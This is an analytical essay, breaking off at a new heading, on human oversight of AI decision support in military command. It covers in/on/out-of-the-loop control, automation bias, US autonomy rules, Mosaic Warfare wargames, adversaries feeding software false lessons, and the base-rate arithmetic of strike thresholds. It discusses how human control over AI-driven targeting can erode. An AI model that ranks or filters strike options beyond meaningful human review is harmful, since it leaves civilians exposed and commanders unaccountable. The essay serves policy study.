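# Human-machine teaming in AI-supported military command and what leaders need to learn

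## What it means for a person to be in the loop

In human-machine teaming, officers and AI systems share the work of a military headquarters. Several armed forces now use AI software to sort intelligence, propose targets or draft plans. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how such systems have been used by the United States against Iran, by Israel in Gaza and by Ukraine against Russia. Officials usually respond to worries about this by saying that a human stays "in the loop". How much that person decides depends on the work done before they give approval.

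Militaries bring in machines mainly because of the volume of data. In a May 2024 note for the UK government, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle argue that operational decisions now depend on more information, arriving faster, than people can absorb. They expect machines to analyse the large data sets and people to handle uncertainty, where experience and intuition matter more. American leaders want this help in almost every area. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that AI gives an advantage in "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

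### One decision in a headquarters

Take an invented case: a division headquarters has orders to hold a river line, and enemy forces are gathering on the far bank.

The decision begins with data on the far bank from drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts. Software trained to recognise objects in images labels some shapes as trucks and others as bridging equipment. The intelligence staff then assesses whether the enemy means to cross here or is feinting. At this stage, AI can combine the feeds, pick out patterns and estimate what the enemy will do next.

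Now the staff prepares courses of action, or candidate plans for the mission. One might be to strike the bridging equipment tonight, another to let the first units cross and attack them with the river at their backs. The US Army does this work through the seven-step military decision-making process. Staff officers receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, war-game each one against likely enemy responses, compare them, seek the commander's approval, and write and issue the order. AI can now draft the candidate plans. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, writes that this produces more options sooner, with less strain on the staff. Gallitelli also warns that predictions based on past behaviour fail when an enemy does something unconventional, and that courage and the will to fight cannot be reduced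 to numbers.

The commander decides whether to take one plan, combine two or send the staff back to work. Her staff turns the choice into orders, again with software that can route units and allocate supplies, and the orders are carried out with guns or aircraft.

After a strike, somebody has to find out what it did. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that this information often reaches the headquarters through the same data systems that informed the decision. If the software mistook farm trailers for bridging equipment before the strike, it may well count them as destroyed bridging equipment afterwards, and the staff will read the count as success. Armies have fooled themselves in similar ways without AI. In Vietnam, American units measured progress by enemy dead and inflated the figures to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which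 only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

### Boyd's cycle

The best-known account of military decisions as a cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. He described combat as a repeated process of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. Observing means taking in information. Orienting means making sense of it using training, experience and existing beliefs about the enemy. Deciding means choosing a response, and acting means carrying it out. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again.

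Boyd argued that when two opponents each go through the observe-orient-decide-act loop, the faster side changes the situation before the other has finished responding to the last change, so the slower side's actions fit what is happening less and less.

The promise of a faster OODA loop makes AI attractive to militaries. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for serious attention to the risks, still counts this speed among the technology's military benefits. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, said that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and staffs will have to go through the loop, ABC17 News reported. Decision-centric warfare, which is based on the same hope, seeks to win by making better and faster decisions than the enemy and by making the enemy's decisions harder.

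But speed helps a side only if it has oriented itself more or less correctly. Orientation is also the stage at which software's labels and rankings have most of their influence. By the time a commander looks at a map with forty red symbols, much of the interpretation has already been done.

People also get this step wrong without machines. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine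 make such a decision in close ground combat, because he believes that reading intent from context takes judgement that computation cannot supply. One officer's recollection after seventeen years cannot show how often people or machines make this mistake, but it does show that a decision is not safe simply because a human made it.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when they must approve each action, on the loop when they watch and can stop an action, and out of the loop when no person takes part.

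The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop because it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that steers itself to a target its crew chose. A human-supervised weapon has an operator on the loop, who can monitor an engagement and halt it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the Pentagon's formal definition of an autonomous weapon system also includes human-supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to fire.

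A decision support system fires nothing. It is software that analyses data and offers estimates or options which a person may accept or reject. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for leaders to consider, is the best-known example. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, calls the difference between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain" the critical one, in remarks that Task & Purpose published. (The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.)

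A headquarters can gradually cross this line without removing the human. Suppose the software in the river case examines ten thousand vehicles overnight, lists forty in order of priority, and names the two weapons it rates best for each. The commander has an hour before the vehicles move, which is ninety seconds for each. She is in the loop by any definition, because nothing happens without her approval and she may refuse all forty.

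But she cannot choose any of the 9,960 vehicles that the software left out, because she does not know about them. Nobody was in the loop for those vehicles. She is also unlikely to think of a third option, such as following a truck to see where it goes. In ninety seconds she can check little more than whether an entry looks like the ones she has already approved.

Annett and Giordano describe this as a change from decision-maker to supervisor. The officer keeps the authority to decide, but filtering, ranking and a faster tempo limit how she can use it. As autonomy increases further, they argue, human influence moves to those who design and authorise the system, and it becomes harder to say who is accountable for an outcome. They offer no measurements, but others share their concern. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, and that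 AI shortens the time in which anyone could intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

It is fair to object that commanders have always depended on staffs who chose what to show them, and that a tired captain filters information too. But a commander can question the captain, and she knows from experience which of her officers exaggerate. Tests of the software alone will not show whether she can learn to judge software in the same way. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes this point about current evaluations of AI models, which provide little evidence about how people use the models under time pressure and inside a hierarchy.

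### Trusting too much and too little

Even a commander with plenty of time can misjudge how far to rely on a machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the software labels a school bus as a missile launcher and an officer orders the strike. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the software misses a column under trees and no analyst looks there.

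Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's output when it should be followed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

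Neither fault is easy to recognise in a single case, because both are defined by how much reliance the machine's accuracy warrants. An officer who has no other information and follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will be wrong about five times in 100, and may have shown no bias. A commander's approval of 39 out of 40 entries doesn't prove much either, since she may have approved them without scrutiny or the list may have been good.

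Better software does not eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who seldom see a system fail have little reason to keep checking it, which is why the rules on military AI emphasize training so heavily.

### What the rules require

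The central American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, which demands less than many people assume. A US government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" "a flexible term", whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgement means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and the directive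 does not require a person to approve each shot. Annett and Giordano overstate the directive when they describe it as mandating human involvement in all engagements.

The directive is more definite about training. It requires training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must also approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

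Much of the AI in a headquarters seems to fall outside these requirements. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and this exclusion appears to cover software that ranks targets for a commander's approval. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close the gap by treating the software kill chain itself as a weapon system.

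The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in November 2023, covers military AI in general but is not legally binding. Under its training provision, states should train both the people who use such systems and those who approve their use to understand the systems' capabilities and limits well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". On a plain reading, that includes the commander with her list of forty. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Kahn and colleagues still quoted the 2023 wording in May 2026, and there has been no confirmed change to it since.

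Other governments use different terms. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Taken literally, control is a more demanding standard than judgement, because a person can exercise judgement about a weapon without being able to stop it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the American directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for an AI curriculum for national security personnel that covers the limitations of AI as well as its uses. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rushed update, and asked what would prevent it from shortening testing or limiting commanders' ability to exercise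 judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of December 2026 there is no confirmation that the Pentagon has issued the new text, so the 2023 wording is the latest that anyone can rely on.

Congress may write the phrase into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the annual defence bill, along with some detail that the directive's phrase lacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft requires systems to allow a human to supervise and intervene, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would at least let an investigator reconstruct why those forty vehicles made the list. The draft would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy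 Is Up For Debate*, published while the bill was still waiting to reach the Senate floor, noted that the draft does not specify what that judgement would involve.

So the law and policy refer to human judgement without describing it, and describing it requires evidence on three questions. How does command change when machines do much of the sensing, sorting and drafting? Do a person and a machine judge better together than either would alone? What do senior leaders have to learn before their approval of a machine's proposal counts as a decision?

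## Theories of what the machine does and what the commander keeps

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives the fullest account of decision-centric warfare. The American way of fighting relies on precision weapons, stealth and long-range networks, which other militaries now have too. Clark, Patt and Schramm therefore doubt that the United States can keep winning by destroying enemy forces until they can no longer fight. They would rather give the enemy several problems at once, so that he fails to reach his objectives even if much of his force survives.

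In Mosaic Warfare, a DARPA concept, commanders would combine many small units, some uncrewed, and recombine them as the fight changes. They would use AI because a human staff would struggle to manage so many units. Clark and colleagues also expect jamming to cut junior commanders off from senior ones, leaving them to plan without a staff of their own.

### From small units to many options

A modern destroyer carries its own sensors, command centre and weapons. Clark and colleagues would replace some of these ships with simpler ones that each do fewer jobs. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers.

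Some invented numbers show the attraction. Three destroyers that each fight only with what they carry have three ways between them to find a target, decide on it and strike it. If the same money bought six sensor drones, three command posts and six missile boats, all able to exchange data, any sensor could work with any command post and any boat, which makes 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 combinations. Sinking one missile boat would remove only a sixth of the options, compared with a third for a destroyer.

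Clark and colleagues score a force's complexity by the natural logarithm of this number, so the destroyers would score 1.1 and the mixed force 4.7. The score counts every theoretical combination, though some of the 108 may be useless and the enemy may not notice the difference between others.

To manage such a force, they divide the work into "human command" and "machine control". The division commander on her river line, for example, settles her overall approach and types in the tasks: find the bridging equipment, jam the radios around it, and destroy it before dawn. For each task she sets a priority, a time and the risk she will accept. She also enters her estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The control system lists units it can reach by radio, keeping the number small enough for one person to manage, and she chooses which to release.

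The system then queries each unit about what it can contribute. Units return bids based on their distance, equipment and condition, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers to passengers. The system simulates combinations of units and tactics and proposes one or more courses of action. The commander accepts one, or changes the tasks and runs the system again. Her staff sends the orders, although the system might later do this itself.

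The commander still sets the aim and limits and gives final approval. She also supplies the assessment of the enemy. If she estimates the enemy at half its real strength, every plan the system offers will rest on that mistake.

*Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, a later Hudson Institute report by Clark, Patt and Walton, calls this goal an "optionality advantage", meaning more workable courses of action than the enemy has. Ordinary planning picks the plan most likely to succeed and sends the leftover units elsewhere, which narrows the commander's choices later. The report proposes delaying such commitments for as long as possible. On the river, that might mean holding the reserve at a crossroads from which it can reach either of two crossing points. The reserve would then reach the right one later than if the commander had guessed correctly at the start.

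Work at RAND, a research organisation, supports part of this. *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2020) uses the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. With three battlefields, a player with two blocks of three soldiers has 6 possible arrangements, all of which leave at least one field empty, while a player who can place the same six soldiers individually has 28. In the simplest version of the game, splitting up helped most when resources were scarce and the opponent's forces came in large blocks. But soldiers in a Blotto game don't need to coordinate. In RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces*, also sponsored by DARPA, researchers found that the benefit depends on getting separate platforms to work together against complex targets, which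 still needs investment. The concept therefore depends heavily on the control system.

### Three wargames with a scripted enemy

Clark and colleagues tried the idea in three wargames set around 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours, and in the third, they attacked a radar and missile network in Tanzania and Kenya. In each game, a "traditional" team used the Pentagon's planned force and drew up its plans by hand. A "mosaic" team had a force of roughly equal capability and a simplified stand-in for the control system, which offered three courses of action per turn.

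The mosaic players planned faster and ran more operations at once. In the third game, the traditional team spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth. Both teams in that game wanted to strike enemy forces across the western Indian Ocean simultaneously, but only the mosaic team succeeded. It lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

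The games could not test the theory's main claim, that complexity degrades the enemy's decisions, because the organisers scripted the enemy's moves and there was no opposing commander to confuse. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that the mosaic team had more people and that the games assumed working logistics, communications, AI and autonomous systems. The mosaic team had both a new force and a new planning tool, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Clark and colleagues accept that the traditional team might have planned faster with a modelling tool of its own.

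Players in the games quickly accepted the control system and most of its plans. But the stand-in system lacked the modelling that a real one would need, and the authors report that players tended to accept its force packages without much questioning. Players also paid close attention to the "figure of merit" the system gave each plan, although it did not truly measure what the force could do. The authors count quick acceptance as a success, but it looks at least as much like automation bias, since nobody had shown that the plans deserved to be accepted.

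DARPA ran another series of games with Marine Corps University and an Army Reserve command, and the results also favoured the concept. The account in War on the Rocks comes from supporters of the concept, who urge the military to develop it faster.

### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

Clark and colleagues expect people to supply creativity while machines supply speed and scale. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, offer an economic reason to think the human contribution will become more valuable. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a truck. Judgement means deciding what each possible result is worth. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and they argue that machines, by making prediction less expensive, similarly increase the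 demand for human judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that this also increases the demand for good data, which is often lacking in war.

Software can estimate how likely it is that the shapes on the far bank of the river are bridging equipment, but the commander still has to decide how many farm workers' lives to risk in destroying them.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Goldfarb and fellow economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans model a choice between a safe action, which has the same value in every situation, and a risky one, whose value depends on the situation. Working out that value for each situation takes effort. Better prediction makes this thinking more valuable only if the thinking is not too difficult. When there are very many possible situations, the effect depends largely on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate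 the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts about a river crossing produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible situations, too many for a commander to work out in advance what she would want in each.

This affects who decides. If a commander can specify beforehand what to do in every case, one judgement of hers can govern thousands of machine actions, and authority moves up to her. If she cannot, somebody has to judge on the spot, often somebody junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay use the same reasoning to sort military work:

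| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The table is a sensible starting point, but it is based on argument rather than testing and predates the use of language models to draft plans. A drafted plan reflects choices about what to risk and what to protect. A commander who accepts one without examining those choices has delegated some of the judgment to the machine, along with the prediction.

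### Whether a machine can orient

Goldfarb and Lindsay match prediction to the "orient" step of Boyd's cycle and judgement to the "decide" step. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects the line between prediction and judgement to blur. Johnson points out that, for Boyd, orientation also drew on culture and upbringing and shaped what people noticed.

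Johnson argues that machines cannot do this for a commander. Like Gallitelli, he expects software trained on past cases to fail in new situations, and he adds that it does badly where data is scarce. An AI system for nuclear crises would have to learn from simulations, because there is so little real experience to train it on. Johnson doubts that machines can reason from a few odd facts to the most plausible explanation and then change their approach, as people do.

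His second argument does not depend on what machines can do. Software that filters what a commander sees, as with the list of forty vehicles, has already influenced her decision. This influence is hard to confine to minor matters, because a small unit's action can have strategic effects. Any filter has this influence, so better software would not remove the problem.

The claim that machines cannot orient is harder to establish. Johnson supports it with theories of war and complexity and with the weaknesses of machine learning as it stood in 2022. He admits that human decisions in the chaos of war are far from perfect, and says only that people's experience and emotions give them "a sporting chance". Tests would have to show whether that chance is better than the machine's. He also defends Boyd's cycle as a helpful analogy against critics who find it too vague to test, but an analogy cannot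 prove that machines will never orient.

### A preference for what can be counted

Peter Layton focuses more on how the two partners change each other. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, he says a human-machine team has a shared cognition that differs from human thinking alone. He expects such teams to give more weight to whatever they can count, because software works with data. For example, the number of destroyed tanks is much easier to measure than an enemy commander's nerve.

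Layton expects human-machine teams to drift towards positional warfare and attrition, because software can model losses much better than it can model panic. Positional warfare puts forces where the enemy must attack them at a disadvantage, and wears him down. Manoeuvre warfare, by contrast, tries to surprise the enemy so badly that his will to resist collapses.

Clark and colleagues predict nearly the opposite, presenting AI as a way for the United States to move from attrition to manoeuvre. Who is right may depend on what designers tell the software to optimise. A system that ranks plans by enemy losses will favour attrition, but ranking them by how few options the enemy has left might avoid this, if somebody can estimate those options. The wargames partly support Layton's mechanism, because the players gave so much attention to an imperfect number.

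Layton's evidence from real wars is weaker. Ukrainian forces began to use Delta, software that combines battlefield information from many sources, much more widely in 2023, when the war was becoming more positional. Layton calls a causal link between the two "conceivable, but unprovable", and armies in the First World War also dug in, without software. The preference for numbers is also older than AI. Reichborn-Kjennerud (2022), in *Mosaic Warfare og fremtidig amerikansk krigføring*, a report for Norway's defence commission, argues that American military thinkers have long treated war as something to calculate, and have neglected morale and will because these do not fit the calculation.

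### A supervisor above the cycle

If software influences every stage of a decision, a person who is involved only at the end has limited control. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) therefore proposes placing the person above the whole decision cycle.

One proposal for command in cognitive warfare, which concerns what people believe and how they behave, mainly addresses the problem of stale information. In the proposal's account of current practice, machines collect and process data early in the cycle and carry out orders at the end, while people are involved throughout the middle. The headquarters samples its surroundings only a few times, so its picture may be out of date by the time anyone acts. In the proposed design, the commander sets the intent, the limits and the criteria for engagement, and machines observe, orient and act within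 those bounds, taking new readings much more often. The commander still makes the decision, on the grounds that nobody would be accountable for the use of force if machines made it.

The proposal gives machines much of the work of orientation, which Johnson says they cannot do. It is also in tension with Annett and Giordano's own warning that supervisors have less room to use their authority, although setting the criteria in advance gives the commander some of that room back.

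But it does not give her more time. If faster machines give her a new list of forty targets every fifteen minutes, her ninety seconds for each target shrink to about twenty-two. She can slow the machines down and lose the advantage of speed, or she can approve targets without examining them properly. Murray and colleagues have not tested how people would cope with this.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, suggests changing the human's role as the situation changes. A person would be in the loop for decisions that could commit a country to escalation, and on the loop when tempo matters more. A third arrangement, "near the loop", would let people keep shaping the aims and thresholds the machine works with. The essay does not explain who would switch between these arrangements, or how anyone would recognise in time that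 a routine engagement had become dangerous.

### Escalation, initiative and an enemy who adapts

Critics of decision-centric warfare worry that speed could make wars harder to control. Reichborn-Kjennerud objects that current American thinking equates speed with victory and assumes that winning battles will achieve the political aim. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that targeting in seconds leaves less time for moral deliberation and may increase escalation.

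Clark and colleagues concede that an enemy who cannot make sense of American deployments may take them as preparation for an attack and strike first. They propose keeping large, familiar units among the forces that face rivals from day to day. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark adds that small units would let the United States respond proportionately to a minor provocation, whereas today it must often choose between a few vulnerable ships and an oversized formation. Goldfarb and Lindsay question whether wars would speed up at all. They expect opponents to avoid the situations in which AI does well, so that wars drag on without a clear result. All of these predictions depend on how enemy leaders interpret what they see, which the scripted wargames left out.

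Another dispute concerns mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* quotes US Army doctrine, which defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution". Clark believes machine control would help, because a junior officer cut off from headquarters and without a staff tends to fall back on habits the enemy can predict, and software could offer her alternatives.

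In the wargames, players who rejected the system's plans could not write their own, and had to change their tasks and run the system again. Clark and colleagues wanted this rule because it kept players from returning to habit, but in the field it would leave a lieutenant less freedom than doctrine promises. Good data links also tempt generals to interfere, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns of micromanagement at the expense of mission command.

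Others argue that AI can support initiative among subordinates. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense the reports that go up the chain of command and distil the guidance that comes down. Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?* gives the example of a section leader who can question a database as easily as a colleague, and so can act within the intent of a commander she cannot reach. Both sides may well be describing the same network. It will support initiative if senior officers leave their subordinates alone, which no software feature guarantees.

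The enemy's ability to adapt may be the most serious difficulty. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. He may also corrupt the data, or try to divide an alliance over the morality of using such weapons. Clark and colleagues at the Hudson Institute describe a subtler trick, in which he uses feints to teach the software false lessons. Suppose he pulls back from a bend in the river every time the division sends drones over it. The software learns that drones clear the bend, but on the night of the real crossing he stays. Clark and colleagues see this danger when an algorithm builds plans without supervision, so their concept needs people who notice when success has come too easily.

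The enemy may have similar ideas. Clark describes the Chinese army's System Destruction Warfare as an effort to attack an opponent's ability to get accurate information while feeding him false data. Chinese military writers call war in which AI plays a central part "intelligentized". Johnson cites researchers in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, who expect AI to automate the OODA loop in commanding autonomous weapons, and expect machines to increasingly replace human observation and judgement. They also stress training and the human-machine interface. These accounts come through Western analysts. The newspaper articles reflect some Chinese writers' expectations, not doctrine, and the army may act differently.

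### Judging the team as well as the model

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability, the focus of much of the debate about military AI, is the right test for only some tasks. If software misidentifies a vehicle, someone can in principle check the vehicle and retrain the model. Nobody can check a prediction of enemy intent that way before acting on it, and the answer may remain in dispute afterwards. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no right answer.

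For mysteries, he would assess the whole team, including its people, software, data and procedures, in the setting where it works. Representational fit means the team detects what matters and presents it clearly. Inferential fit means it produces plausible explanations suited to the context. Adaptive fit means it acts in time and revises its picture when feedback shows a problem. On the river, an image classifier that labels 98 in 100 vehicles correctly would do well in a reliability test, but the team would still have failed if nobody asked why the enemy had left his bridging equipment in plain sight.

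This describes a commander's problem better than a model's accuracy score does, but it is much harder to turn into a test. Almost any team will seem to have fitted its environment after a victory, so judging fit by results has the same difficulty Pfaff raises about judging plans. He acknowledges that it is easy to measure whether a decision was faster but hard to measure whether it was better. In *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021) had already told the Pentagon to define a measure of merit for Mosaic Warfare, and Annett asks for measures of decision quality.

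Without such measures, theorists can explain how a commander might rely too much on a ranked list, but they cannot say how often this happens or how much harm it does. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, wrote that the true impact of generative AI on human thinking and decision-making was still unexplored. The economics of prediction also cannot show whether a particular commander improves on the machine's forecast or makes it worse. Finding out requires comparing results with and without her on questions with known answers.

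## The arithmetic of acting on a machine's estimate

Counting correct answers can be a misleading way to judge whether a commander improves on a machine's forecast. She also needs a probability before she can act on the forecast. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a ranked list of targets she might be given, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the collateral damage. A confidence level of 95 percent may be much weaker grounds for a strike than it seems.

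### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose the town across the river has 10,000 buildings and the enemy is using 100 of them. (All numbers in the river example are invented.) Software examines every building and correctly classifies 95 percent of the military ones and 95 percent of the civilian ones. It flags 95 of the 100 military buildings, but it also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is 495. So the commander gets a list of 590 buildings, of which only 95, or about 16 percent, are military.

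The base rate, which is how common a thing is among all the cases examined, before any evidence about one case, explains this result. Here 1 percent of the buildings are military, so the software has ninety-nine chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to find a target.

Doctors also misjudge what a positive test result means. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where a mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, about 7 percent of those who test positive have it. Doctors asked for that figure often answer 80 percent. An officer who hears that a system is "95 percent accurate" and concludes that an object it flags as military is 95 percent likely to be military is making much the same mistake.

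The software is 19 times as likely to flag a military building as a civilian one (95 percent against 5 percent). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it gives a quick way to do the sum. Before the flag, the odds that a building was military were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16 percent. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of rare violence, calculates that at a base rate of 1 percent the ratio must reach 99 before a flag is right even half the time. To be right 90 percent of the time, it would have to reach 891. Software that still found 95 of the 100 military buildings could then wrongly flag only about 11 of the 9,900 civilian ones.

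The same software would do much better in a district where the enemy occupied half the buildings, because 95 percent of its flags would be right. The commander therefore needs to know where the software looked. The base rate is higher if her analysts pointed it at a compound from which guns had been firing than if it searched the whole town for anything suspicious. Stricter criteria would reduce false alarms, but *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that they usually also make the software miss more real targets.

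The commander should also be careful with the phrase "false positive rate". In statistics it means the share of civilian buildings that the software flags, which is 5 percent here. Others use it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 84 percent here. The legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) often uses it in the second sense in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. When a briefer quotes a rate of 5 percent, she should ask whether that is a share of civilian buildings or of flags.

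### How sure is sure enough

A 16 percent chance may justify sending a drone for another look, but it is a poor reason to bomb a building. How sure the commander should be before striking depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Let C be the cost of striking a civilian building by mistake and B the cost of leaving a military one alone. If p is the probability that the building is military, striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × B. Striking is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

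p > C / (B + C)

If she considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed target, then C = 9B and she should strike only above 90 percent. If she considers it ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the same rule for fields such as medicine and fraud detection, where the threshold is low because a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm. A doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy should order the biopsy once the estimated chance of cancer reaches 10 percent.

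C and B express how much harm to civilians the commander, and those who write her rules of engagement, will risk to stop the crossing, so no engineer can find them in the data. But somebody always sets their ratio, because every cut-off implies one. If the software lists every building that scores above 80 percent and the staff strikes whatever it lists, they are treating a wrong strike as four times as bad as a missed target, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

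Wolf illustrates the dilemma of setting such a cut-off with a report in +972 Magazine, whose accuracy is in dispute and which Wolf does not assume to be true. According to the report, the Israeli system Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and proposed those above a threshold as targets. Suppose people who match a profile completely are 99 percent likely to be fighters, but only half of all fighters match it completely. Accepting partial matches finds more of the fighters but also puts more civilians on the list.

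Lawyers usually state thresholds in words. American rules have required "reasonable certainty" in Iraq and "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, calls a single threshold an oversimplification and argues that an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm. The formula gives the same result. If the building may be the headquarters directing the crossing, the commander might put C at only three times B, which lowers the threshold to 75 percent.

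Schmitt would also discount a target's value by the chance that destroying it achieves nothing. If destroying an ordinary command post has only an even chance of disrupting the crossing, B halves and the threshold rises from 90 to about 95 percent.

Schmitt would probably resist putting numbers on any of this. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) objected to treating certainty as a fixed threshold, and Schmitt says that well-trained attackers do most of the weighing intuitively. The law also limits how a commander can use the formula. The revised Pentagon manual requires her to presume that a building is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise, so she could hardly justify a strike at 16 percent by declaring the target immensely valuable.

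Numbers can also displace the judgement they are meant to express. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, warns that they often overshadow humanitarian concerns. Its example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a preset number of civilian casualties used to help decide whether an attack is proportionate. C and B carry the same risk, and they cover only mistaken identity. A strike on a real command post may still kill the family next door, and the commander has to weigh that harm separately.

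I would still rather she wrote the ratio down.

 Her staff can question a ratio on paper, and they cannot question one that exists only as a setting in the software.

### Why a score may not be a probability

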